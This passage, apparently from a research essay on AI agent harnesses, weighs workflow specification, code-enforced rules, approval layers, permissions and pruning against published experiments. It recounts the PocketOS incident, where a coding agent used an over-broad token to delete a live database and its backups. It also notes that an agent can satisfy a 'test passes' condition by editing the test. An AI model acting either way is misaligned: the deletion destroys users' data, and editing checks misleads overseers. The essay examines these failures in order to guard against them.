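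One experiment does test it, by randomly altering 10% of the scores. Attack success barely changed, rising from 35.98% to 36.34% according to the paper's text and from 45.15% to 45.61% according to its table. Task success fell noticeably, from 63.63% to 59.37%. Random errors are also easier to handle than systematic ones, because averaging over several samples reduces them. If the scorer misjudges a whole type of action, all 200 samples contain the same error and averaging doesn't remove it.

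### Consistent runs are not always safe runs

A developer could instead try to reduce surprises by making every run follow the same path. Dhage (2026) measured how far a strict harness achieves this in *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*. One task was to calculate expected credit losses for 12 loans, four of them deliberately invalid, and the other was to classify ten contract clauses. Both tasks had four fixed stages. Two open-weight models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-27B, attempted each task 100 times under each condition.

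The first harness enforced the order of the stages, allowed exactly one tool in each, checked the output and limited retries. A second version also required the agent to submit a plan in a fixed format, and code checked the plan before any tool could run. The table gives the reproducibility rate, the share of runs whose complete record matches the most common one.

| Task and model | No harness | First harness | With checked plan |
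|---|---|---|---|
| Credit losses, Qwen | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Contract clauses, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Credit losses, Gemma | 0.42 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Contract clauses, Gemma | 0.56 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

The first harness significantly improved reproducibility in one of the four cells and worsened it in two. With the checked plan, reproducibility rates were 0.98 to 1.00. The abstract reports 1.000 in all four cells, but the table has 0.98 for Qwen on credit losses, where the model twice failed to call a tool even after retries.

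Most of these changes come from differences in the wording of the plan, such as "load_document" in one run and "Load Document" in another. The agents' tools, stages and outputs were already nearly identical from run to run. The second harness records a standard version of the plan instead of the model's own text, so differences in wording disappear from the record. Task success was between 0.97 and 1.00 throughout. The checked plan made Gemma 41 to 47% slower than with no harness, and Qwen 14 to 25% faster.

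As Dhage points out, a run can be deterministic and wrong. An agent that deletes the wrong file every time is perfectly reproducible. Consistency still helps somewhat with safety, because a mistake that occurs in every run will show up in the first test, whereas agent B's database failure probably won't. But 100 identical runs only rule out a deviation rate above about 3%, and all 100 had the same input, while a rare failure may be triggered only by an unusual situation, such as a missing password or a full disk. Dhage's two tasks also don't include branching or judgement.

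### Rules in the prompt and rules in code

A more direct way to prevent a harmful action is to forbid it, either in the prompt or in code. Qi and colleagues, who also favour code for workflows, argue that only code can guarantee compliance with such rules. For example, one of their own agents is instructed, when adding a feature, to run the linter (a program that checks code for errors) before any commit and to check that the automated tests pass before merging. They expect a model to forget such procedural rules sooner than rules about naming, because it has to keep track of where it is in the task to follow them.

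The argument is sound for rules that code can check, but their experiment doesn't measure safety, because they counted successes rather than harmful actions. Their agent for operating a computer screen, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded on 86.8% of tasks within 15 steps, compared with 72.1% for the same model on the public leaderboard with up to 100 steps. They didn't test the coded control flow separately from the rest of the agent.

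*Who Holds the Pen?* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a direct comparison. Its system, SpecHarness, turns an agent's instructions into a list of obligations. The harness enforces an obligation when there is a reliable way to check it, and the agent can finish only when evidence shows that it has met every mandatory obligation. Ambiguous or subjective requirements remain advice. Seven models attempted the 87 tasks of SkillsBench both with and without SpecHarness.

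The average pass rate rose from 61.1% to 73.1%, and the share of unmet requirements fell from 17.4% to 9.3%. The share of runs that the system accepted as finished although they failed the benchmark's tests fell from 32.8% to 12.8%. The 32.8% figure is doubtful. By the paper's definition it should equal the failure rate of 38.9%, because an ordinary agent's claim to have finished is always accepted, but the two rates match for only three of the seven models. SpecHarness also gives agents feedback and chances to repair their work, so enforcement alone may not explain the gains.

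With GPT-5.6 Sol, removing the evidence requirement for finishing raised the share of wrongly accepted runs from 6.9% to 25.3%. Letting unreliable checks block the agent lowered the share from 6.9% to 5.7%, but the agent then kept only 90.3% of the successes it had without SpecHarness, compared with 96.8% for the full system. A developer who turns every instruction into a hard rule will therefore lose some runs that would have succeeded.

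The timing of a check is crucial for severe failures. On SkillsBench, only 44% of the enforceable obligations were checks that could stop an action before it happened. The other 56% checked the action's effects afterwards, in an isolated environment. Checking afterwards is good enough for a badly formatted file, but it can't prevent a database from being deleted.

### What an approval layer adds

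In *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds*, Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026) present E-Ledger, a harness that translates a company's written policies into code. The code checks every proposed action before the agent takes it, and can allow the action, block it, or request more information first. They tested E-Ledger on simulated office work, where actions can have hidden effects.

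With GLM-5.3-Flash, the complete harness finished 80% of tasks and complied with policy on 95%. Without the approval layer, it still finished 80%, but compliance fell to 90%, and the share of tasks finished without a violation fell from 75% to 70%. We would expect this pattern if approval prevents harm that completion rates don't measure. But the test had only 20 tasks, so each five-point drop is a single task. A policy violation in a simulated office is also much less severe than the loss of a company's data.

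Gao and colleagues found larger differences when they compared an agent that had no harness with one that had a basic version of the whole harness. Averaged over four models, the harness raised compliance from 66% to 91% but lowered completion from 50% to 42.5%. With GPT-5.6-Terra, it raised compliance from 75% to 100% but lowered completion from 55% to 35%. The share of tasks this model finished without a violation stayed at 35%, so the harness prevented violations without making the model more useful.

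Code can also enforce a correct rule using wrong information. In one of their examples, assigning a piece of equipment to an employee silently raises its priority, which makes a later transfer a violation. A check that still uses the old priority will approve the transfer. When the researchers removed the harness's record of such hidden effects, compliance fell to 85% and violation-free completion to 40%, a much larger drop than removing the approval layer caused.

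### The PocketOS deletion

An agent restrained only by written instructions can do severe damage, as an incident in April 2026 shows. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, on 24 April. Most of the public information comes from the company's founder, Jer Crane.

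The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with its login credentials and tried to fix it alone. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the agent used an access token that was meant for a limited purpose but gave broad permissions at Railway, the company's cloud provider. A single nine-second call deleted a storage volume, with no confirmation step. The backups were on the same volume, and the most recent restore point elsewhere was months old.

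HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* reports an estimated loss of three months of data. Rental firms lost reservations, and some had no records for customers arriving to collect their cars. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) gives a slightly different cause, that the agent misinterpreted an instruction to clean up unused resources.

The agent's explanation afterwards, which many reports called a confession, is text a model produced when asked what had gone wrong, so it isn't reliable evidence of why the agent acted. It does quote one of the agent's instructions, which forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. Read literally, that instruction didn't cover the call that did the damage, because the call went to a cloud provider and Git is a system for tracking versions of code.

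Enforcing that exact instruction in code would therefore not have saved the database either, because a program that blocked dangerous git commands would have let the call through. A token that worked only in staging would have stopped the call, whatever the agent believed about the volume, and backups stored elsewhere would have made the damage much smaller. One incident can't show how often agents do this, but it shows that where a rule applies matters as much as whether code enforces it.

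### Open plans with closed permissions

A longer workflow would have done little to protect PocketOS. A developer writing stages for a routine task in a test environment wouldn't have included deleting a live database, but an agent that meets a credentials problem partway through a specified stage can improvise then, just as it can after the last stage.

How many stages to specify and what permissions to give the agent are therefore separate decisions. Suppose an agent tries to change the live database in one run out of 1,000 when it plans most of the date repair itself, and in one out of 2,000 when every stage is specified. Removing its access to the live database prevents the damage in both cases, so the developer can leave seven of the ten stages unspecified without putting the database at risk.

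Restrictions sometimes block useful actions. If these false alarms stop 2% of runs regardless of the number of stages, they add 0.02 to the loss in the stopping rule and don't change the best number of stages. If they happen mainly in the part that the agent plans alone, they add to the tail risk of the remainder and make another stage slightly more worthwhile.

Permissions matter more under partial specification because many irreversible actions, such as sending a report, merging code or making a payment, typically come near the end of a task, where the agent makes its own plan. A developer can require approval before a payment without prescribing the steps that lead to it. The PocketOS deletion is a reason to attach this requirement to the action itself, since a destructive call can also come in the middle of a task.

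A shared risk budget can block legitimate late actions. If the agent has used 12 of its 20 points on earlier steps, a final action rated at 10 points will fail the check, even though the developer wanted it from the start. The developer could reserve part of the budget for known final actions, or have a person approve them separately.

Permissions cannot prevent harm from actions the agent is allowed to take. For example, an agent with permission to email clients can send them the wrong figures. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) tested agents built on 12 models and found that attacks aimed at clear boundaries, such as those against making unauthorised decisions or gaining extra privileges, succeeded relatively rarely. The more prominent weaknesses were in keeping to the goal and relying on sound information over a long run, which access limits do little to correct. A specified late stage, such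 as comparing the figures with the source data before sending them, may be worth adding to catch these failures. None of these experiments varied the number of specified stages while measuring severe harm, so it is not known how much protection such a stage would give.

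## How to choose the amount of structure for a given task

A developer can find out where to stop specifying a task by writing a full workflow, making copies that stop after 0, 1, 2 and more stages, and comparing how all the versions perform on the same tasks. The ten-line date program would have eleven versions, from no lines to all ten. Wang and colleagues recommend this comparison for cases where their stopping rule fails, but it is a good default in any case because it doesn't depend on the rule's assumptions.

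The versions of the workflow being compared should differ only in where they stop, so they need the same model, guidance, tools, permissions and total budget of turns or tokens. The equal budget matters because longer workflows in the addition simulations benefited from having more draws. A short version also has to hide the omitted stages from the agent. The workflow has to suit the whole class of tasks, because if its author worked from the solution to a test task, the first stages might give away part of the answer.

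For each run, the developer records success, cost, time and any serious damage, and checks whether the agent carried out the specified stages, since agents sometimes skip them. *Trace-to-Architecture* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar check into a method for revising harnesses automatically. Before testing an edit, a development agent writes down which failed tasks the edit should fix and which successful ones it must not break. The agent accepts the edit only if both conditions hold and the run records show that the edit took effect. With three models, the resulting harnesses scored 6 to 30 points higher on average than the best competing method, although the development agent judged its own edits.

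Severe failures need to be counted separately because a better average score can hide them. In simulated science experiments, one of the competing methods raised Qwen3.5-27B's average score from 23.1 to 29.5, but the share of runs with a fatal failure rose from 27.9% to 30.3%. Even if a version does no serious damage in 1,050 runs, its true rate of serious damage could be as high as 1 in 350 runs (the 95% upper limit), so the test can't replace limits on permissions.

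The version that succeeds most often can also cost more to run. Suppose a three-stage version succeeds 72.6% of the time at $0.50 a run, and the full workflow succeeds 67.0% of the time at $0.30. The three-stage version is then better only if a success is worth more than about $3.57, which is the extra $0.20 a run divided by the 5.6-point gain in success rate.

### How many runs the comparison needs

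Those two success rates come from the worked example of the stopping rule. To detect a difference between success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, a developer needs approximately this many independent runs of each version:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\text{level}} + z_{\text{power}})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

For a two-sided test at the 5% level, $z_{\text{level}}$ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, $z_{\text{power}}$ is 0.84. The square of their sum is 7.85, the term in square brackets is 0.420, and the squared difference is 0.00314, so $n$ is about 1,050. Testing all six versions in the example, from none to five stages, would take about 6,300 runs.

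Pairing the runs by task can reduce this number. Tasks on which both versions succeed or both fail don't help to separate them, so the noise comes only from tasks on which their results differ. If that happens on a share $w$ of tasks, the developer needs about $7.85\,w/(p_1-p_2)^2$ tasks, running each version once on each task.

| Share of tasks with different outcomes | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 42% (outcomes unrelated) | 1,050 |
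| 31% | 780 |
| 20% | 500 |
| 10% | 250 |

Real comparisons fall at both ends of this range. *HarnessMinusMinus* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested modified versions of two coding harnesses on 98 programming tasks. The modified DeepSeek Harness solved 22 tasks that the original failed and failed 8 that the original solved (p = 0.016), so outcomes differed on 31% of tasks. The modified Codex harness gained five tasks and lost five, so outcomes differed on 10%.

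Pairing, which means testing both versions of a workflow on the same tasks, saves the most runs when tasks vary widely in difficulty, because both versions then succeed on the easy tasks and fail on the hard ones. If every task had the same chance of success, pairing would save no runs. Repeating each task also reduces noise, but running 100 tasks ten times each gives weaker evidence about new tasks than running 1,000 tasks once, because the best workflow may vary from task to task.

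Few developers have even 250 comparable tasks. Those with fewer can look for large differences by testing the agent with no workflow, with partial workflows of one or two lengths, and with the full workflow.

When a developer tests several versions and picks the one with the highest score, that score is partly luck. If six versions all succeed 70% of the time and each gets 100 runs, the highest score will average about 76%. The developer should therefore pick a version using one set of tasks, then compare it with the main alternative on new tasks.

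### Estimating stage cost and tail risk

The comparison shows which version does best, but not which stages cause the failures. To estimate stage cost, the developer can count the runs that are still recoverable after each stage. Suppose 188 of 200 runs are recoverable after the first stage, 171 after the second and 160 after the third. The second stage kept 171 of 188 runs recoverable, so its stage cost is $-\ln(171/188)$, or about 0.095. The stage costs of the first and third are 0.062 and 0.066. The 95% confidence interval for the second stage is about 0.05 to 0.14, so 200 runs are not enough to show that it is worse than the others.

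Recoverability is hard to judge because nobody can try every continuation. The developer can save the state, restart the agent from it several times, and count the state as recoverable if at least one attempt succeeds. The state may still be recoverable if every attempt fails, since an agent with a 10% chance of finishing from it will fail ten times in a row 35% of the time. An expert could instead look for a way to finish, but might find one that the agent would never take.

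Counting a difficult state as unrecoverable raises the estimated stage cost and lowers the estimated tail risk, because the tail-risk estimate no longer includes that state. The two errors largely cancel if both estimates use the same states, but not if the developer measures tail risk from clean states prepared by hand.

To estimate tail risk, the developer starts the agent from saved recoverable states and lets it try to finish alone. Each saved state has to include the files, databases, running processes and the text in the agent's context at the handover. Suppose the agent finishes from 83 of 100 states saved after stage 3, and from 93 of 100 saved after stage 4. The tail risks are the failure rates, 0.17 and 0.07, so adding stage 4 lowers the risk by about 0.10, with a 95% interval from roughly 0 to 0.20. If the stage has to lower the risk by more than 0.08 to be worth adding, these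 200 runs can't settle whether it does.

Saved states are more useful for branching. The developer starts a pair of runs from each state saved after stage 3, releasing one copy of the agent immediately and giving the other stage 4 before releasing it. The difference in success is the net value of stage 4, and the developer doesn't have to judge recoverability. Branching works only if the harness reveals stages one at a time, since an agent that has the whole list has already seen stage 4.

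### Dividing a fixed budget among stages

A new stage uses time and tokens that the other stages could have used. Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows*, model this trade-off for agents that work one after another. If stage $j$ may write $L_j$ tokens of output, its reliability is proportional to $1 - e^{-\beta_j L_j}$, where $\beta_j$ measures how quickly extra tokens help. A separate factor for the model's internal reasoning stays fixed. Failures are independent, the workflow succeeds only if every stage does, and the stages share a total of $B$ tokens. The price limit or the time limit determines $B$, whichever is tighter. The best allocation is

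$$L_j = \frac{1}{\beta_j}\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{\beta_j}{\theta}\right)$$

where $\theta$ is the gain in log reliability from one more token, at the value that makes the allocations add up to $B$.

In Yang and Zhu's example, five stages share 12,000 tokens and have $\beta$ values of 0.001, 0.002, 0.0005, 0.003 and 0.0015. The formula gives them about 2,740, 1,700, 4,220, 1,260 and 2,080 tokens, so the stage that improves most slowly gets the most. If internal reasoning never fails, the workflow succeeds 74% of the time, compared with 61% when each stage gets an equal share.

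Under a fixed token budget, how much an added stage lowers the chance of success depends on how many other stages there are. With $\beta = 0.001$, three identical stages of 4,000 tokens each have a 95% chance of all succeeding, while six such stages of 2,000 tokens each have a 42% chance. This exaggerates the effect, because smaller stages are usually easier, but spending many tokens early can leave the agent too few for the rest of the task. Yang and Zhu didn't test the model on real agents, and it assumes that more output always makes a stage more reliable.

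### Removing parts of a harness automatically

Extra instructions can add work without improving the result. *SHARP* (Gao, Wu et al., 2026) describes a shopping agent that had already filled its cart with the right products at the lowest price. Because its instructions told it to look for cheaper alternatives, it made 26 more searches and 26 more product queries without changing its choice. Without that block of instructions, it bought the same products using 74% fewer tokens.

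SHARP is a method for finding such parts. It adapts the idea of pruning from neural networks, where engineers remove the weights that contribute least. The version that aims mainly to save tokens works as follows:

1. Divide the harness by hand into modules, such as tools, blocks of instructions and ways of shortening the history.
2. Switch off one module at a time and run the agent on a set of development tasks, usually 50, recording its score and token use.
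3. For each task, take the median result over all these one-module-off versions as the reference.
4. Protect a module if removing it lowers the score significantly compared with the reference (p ≤ 0.05 in a one-sided paired test).
5. Remove the other modules in order, starting with those whose removal shows the least sign of raising token use.
6. Test the shrinking harness on separate tasks, usually after every three removals.

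The table gives success rates and average tokens per task for Qwen3.5-122B. The shopping benchmark is scored by the share of correct products and coupons rather than by success rate.

| Harness and benchmark | Modules | Full harness | One pruned version | All modules removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, general questions (GAIA) | 27 | 29.4%, 799,000 | 24 removed: 35.0%, 580,000 | 14.4%, 5,000 |
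| PaperQA2, questions on scientific papers | 18 | 61.4%, 1,257,000 | 3 removed: 56.1%, 1,108,000 | 21.9%, 600 |
| LIFE-harness, airline customer service | 44 | 83.3%, 139,000 | 17 removed: 83.3%, 117,000 | 78.3%, 87,000 |
| agentfold, shopping | 23 | 76.1%, 329,000 | 9 removed: 76.0%, 192,000 | 62.3%, 642,000 |

The OpenHands result is good evidence that many modules were redundant on these questions, since eight of the nine pruned versions did at least as well as the full harness. It is weaker evidence that pruning raises success, because the 35.0% score is the best of several on the same 60 tasks, and its lead is only about one standard error if we treat the runs as independent.

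The modules closest to a workflow had mixed effects when removed one at a time. Removing OpenHands' plan for exploring, analysing, testing, implementing and verifying made no difference to success, perhaps because the plan is for software work and GAIA consists of questions. Removing the workflow guidance from PaperQA2 didn't lower success either, but token use reached 1.2 million per task, compared with less than 550,000 for 13 of the other 17 removals. In agentfold, removing the workflow examples lowered the score significantly. Gao and colleagues also cite module ablations in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, a 2026 paper by Pan and colleagues, as evidence that added execution structure doesn't consistently improve results.

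Testing modules one at a time can miss the effect of removing several together. PaperQA2 did no worse on the development tasks without any one of its completion tool, its evidence-gathering tool or its workflow guidance. But when Gao and colleagues removed all three from a version that had already lost 12 modules, success fell from 52.6% to zero. A small test can also fail to show that a module is useful. OpenHands succeeded on 50% of development tasks without its terminal tool, compared with about 60% for a typical one-module removal, but the p-value was 0.084, so the method could still remove the tool.

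Pruning is also risky for modules meant to prevent harm. The method removed OpenHands' guidance on security and on assessing risky actions because neither affected the score enough to be kept. A developer should exclude such modules from the candidates for removal. Unlike truncation, which always removes the last stages, pruning can remove a module that applies at any point in a run.

### Releasing the agent on a condition

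With a fixed handover, the harness gives the agent control after stage 3 regardless of how well the first three stages went. It could instead hand over control when a condition is met. In the date program, the condition might be that the reproduction script fails with the same error as the original test, or that a reviewer has approved the agent's plan.

In the earlier example of inherited errors, half the scripts are good and half are misleading, and the agent finishes 80% of runs with a good script and 40% with a misleading one. Suppose a check passes 90% of good scripts and 30% of misleading ones, and any run that fails it repeats the opening once before release. The share of good scripts then rises from 50% to 65%, and the success rate from 60% to 66%. A perfect check would raise the success rate to 70%. The imperfect check makes 40% of runs repeat the opening, so a fair test would give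 the fixed handover the same extra tokens.

HarnessMinusMinus offers the nearest evidence on conditional release. It aims to remove repeated calls to the model, not stages of a workflow:

1. When the model chooses an action, it can also store later actions with their exact arguments. Each has an earlier action that must finish first and a condition on the results.
2. After every tool result, the harness checks whether a stored action is ready.
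3. If one is ready, the harness runs it without asking the model.
4. Otherwise, control returns to the model, which can store new actions.

A stored plan applies only while its conditions hold. For instance, the model can write a program and store two commands, one to compile it and one to test it if compilation succeeds. If compilation fails, control returns to the model.

On the 98 programming tasks, the modified DeepSeek Harness raised success from 71.4% to 85.7% and cut tokens per task from 96,280 to 11,620. The modified Codex harness left success at 90.8% and cut tokens by 30%. Both versions also changed how the harness managed the model's input and how it ended runs, so stored actions don't explain the whole reduction in tokens. With the DeepSeek Harness, model calls fell by 539, but stored actions directly replaced only 147 of them.

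A separate test on 257 tasks measured the effect of the stored actions alone. Running them cut token use by 19%, but the agent solved four fewer tasks. Jiang and colleagues didn't compare their conditions with a handover at a fixed point, so the evidence supports a modest saving and no gain in success. Scerri and colleagues found that rigid handovers between software and people can fail badly, which gives some reason to expect more from conditions, but a developer would have to test this by adding a conditional version to the truncation experiment.

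The condition for leaving the opening has to check something. *Co-Sight Harness* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026), a study by the telecommunications company ZTE of its own systems, found that 7 of 12 review-rule files in an earlier configuration were empty, so everything passed them. An agent can also meet a condition such as "the test passes" by editing the test. If a condition is too strict, a run may never leave the opening, so the harness needs a limit on retries. ZTE's newer system allows at most three retries per stage.

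### Which tasks favour which choice

Full specification suits fixed procedures that somebody has to audit. An auditor may need a record of every stage and approval, so a stage may be necessary even if it doesn't raise the success rate. These stages can also be made reliable, because their expected output is often clear enough to check. If each of ten stages works 95% of the time, the whole procedure succeeds about 60% of the time. Checking every stage perfectly and retrying each failure once, with the same 95% chance of success, raises that to 98%. If the checks catch only half the failures, overall success is 77%.

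ZTE's system for turning telecommunications requirements into designs is a procedure of this kind, with more than 200 steps. Checks at the end of each activity send faulty work back, and a separate auditor grades the record of the run. On a set of 120 test cases, the share completed without human help rose from 50% to 100%, and the time per case fell from 440 to 159 minutes. ZTE kept the same language model but changed the division of work, document retrieval and evaluation together, so the gain can't be credited to the workflow alone. The documents were also still incomplete, with the four main activities recovering only 59 to 78% of the content in the reference answers. ZTE didn't test a version that left the later stages to the agent.

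Partial specification is most promising for open-ended tasks in which a wrong start has serious consequences. The developer can require the agent to inspect the inputs, reproduce the problem or get approval for its plan, and then leave the remaining steps open because they depend on what the agent finds. Letting the agent choose its own steps only after it meets a condition makes the most sense for these tasks, because an early error affects everything that follows. The case for partial specification here rests mostly on reasoning and small examples, so a truncation experiment would be most valuable on tasks of this kind.

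If the model already solves a task alone, the developer should start with no specified stages. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time fails in only 5% of runs, so even a workflow that prevented all of those failures would do harm if its stages caused more than 5% of runs to fail. Showing an improvement from 95% to 97% would take about 1,500 independent runs of each version, so comparing cost is often more practical. In one GAIA task, Gao and colleagues removed three unneeded modules from OpenHands, and it gave the same correct answer after the same number of model calls, using 32% fewer tokens.

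A team that starts without a workflow can also easily add one later. *Building an internal agent*, a blog post about a system at the company Imprint, describes an agent that was meant to mark code changes in a chat channel once they had been merged. It usually worked, but it sometimes marked changes that were still waiting for review, and colleagues then overlooked them. Imprint still starts every workflow under the model's control and moves it into code only if the model proves unreliable or slow. According to the post, Claude Code can almost always write the code version in one attempt.
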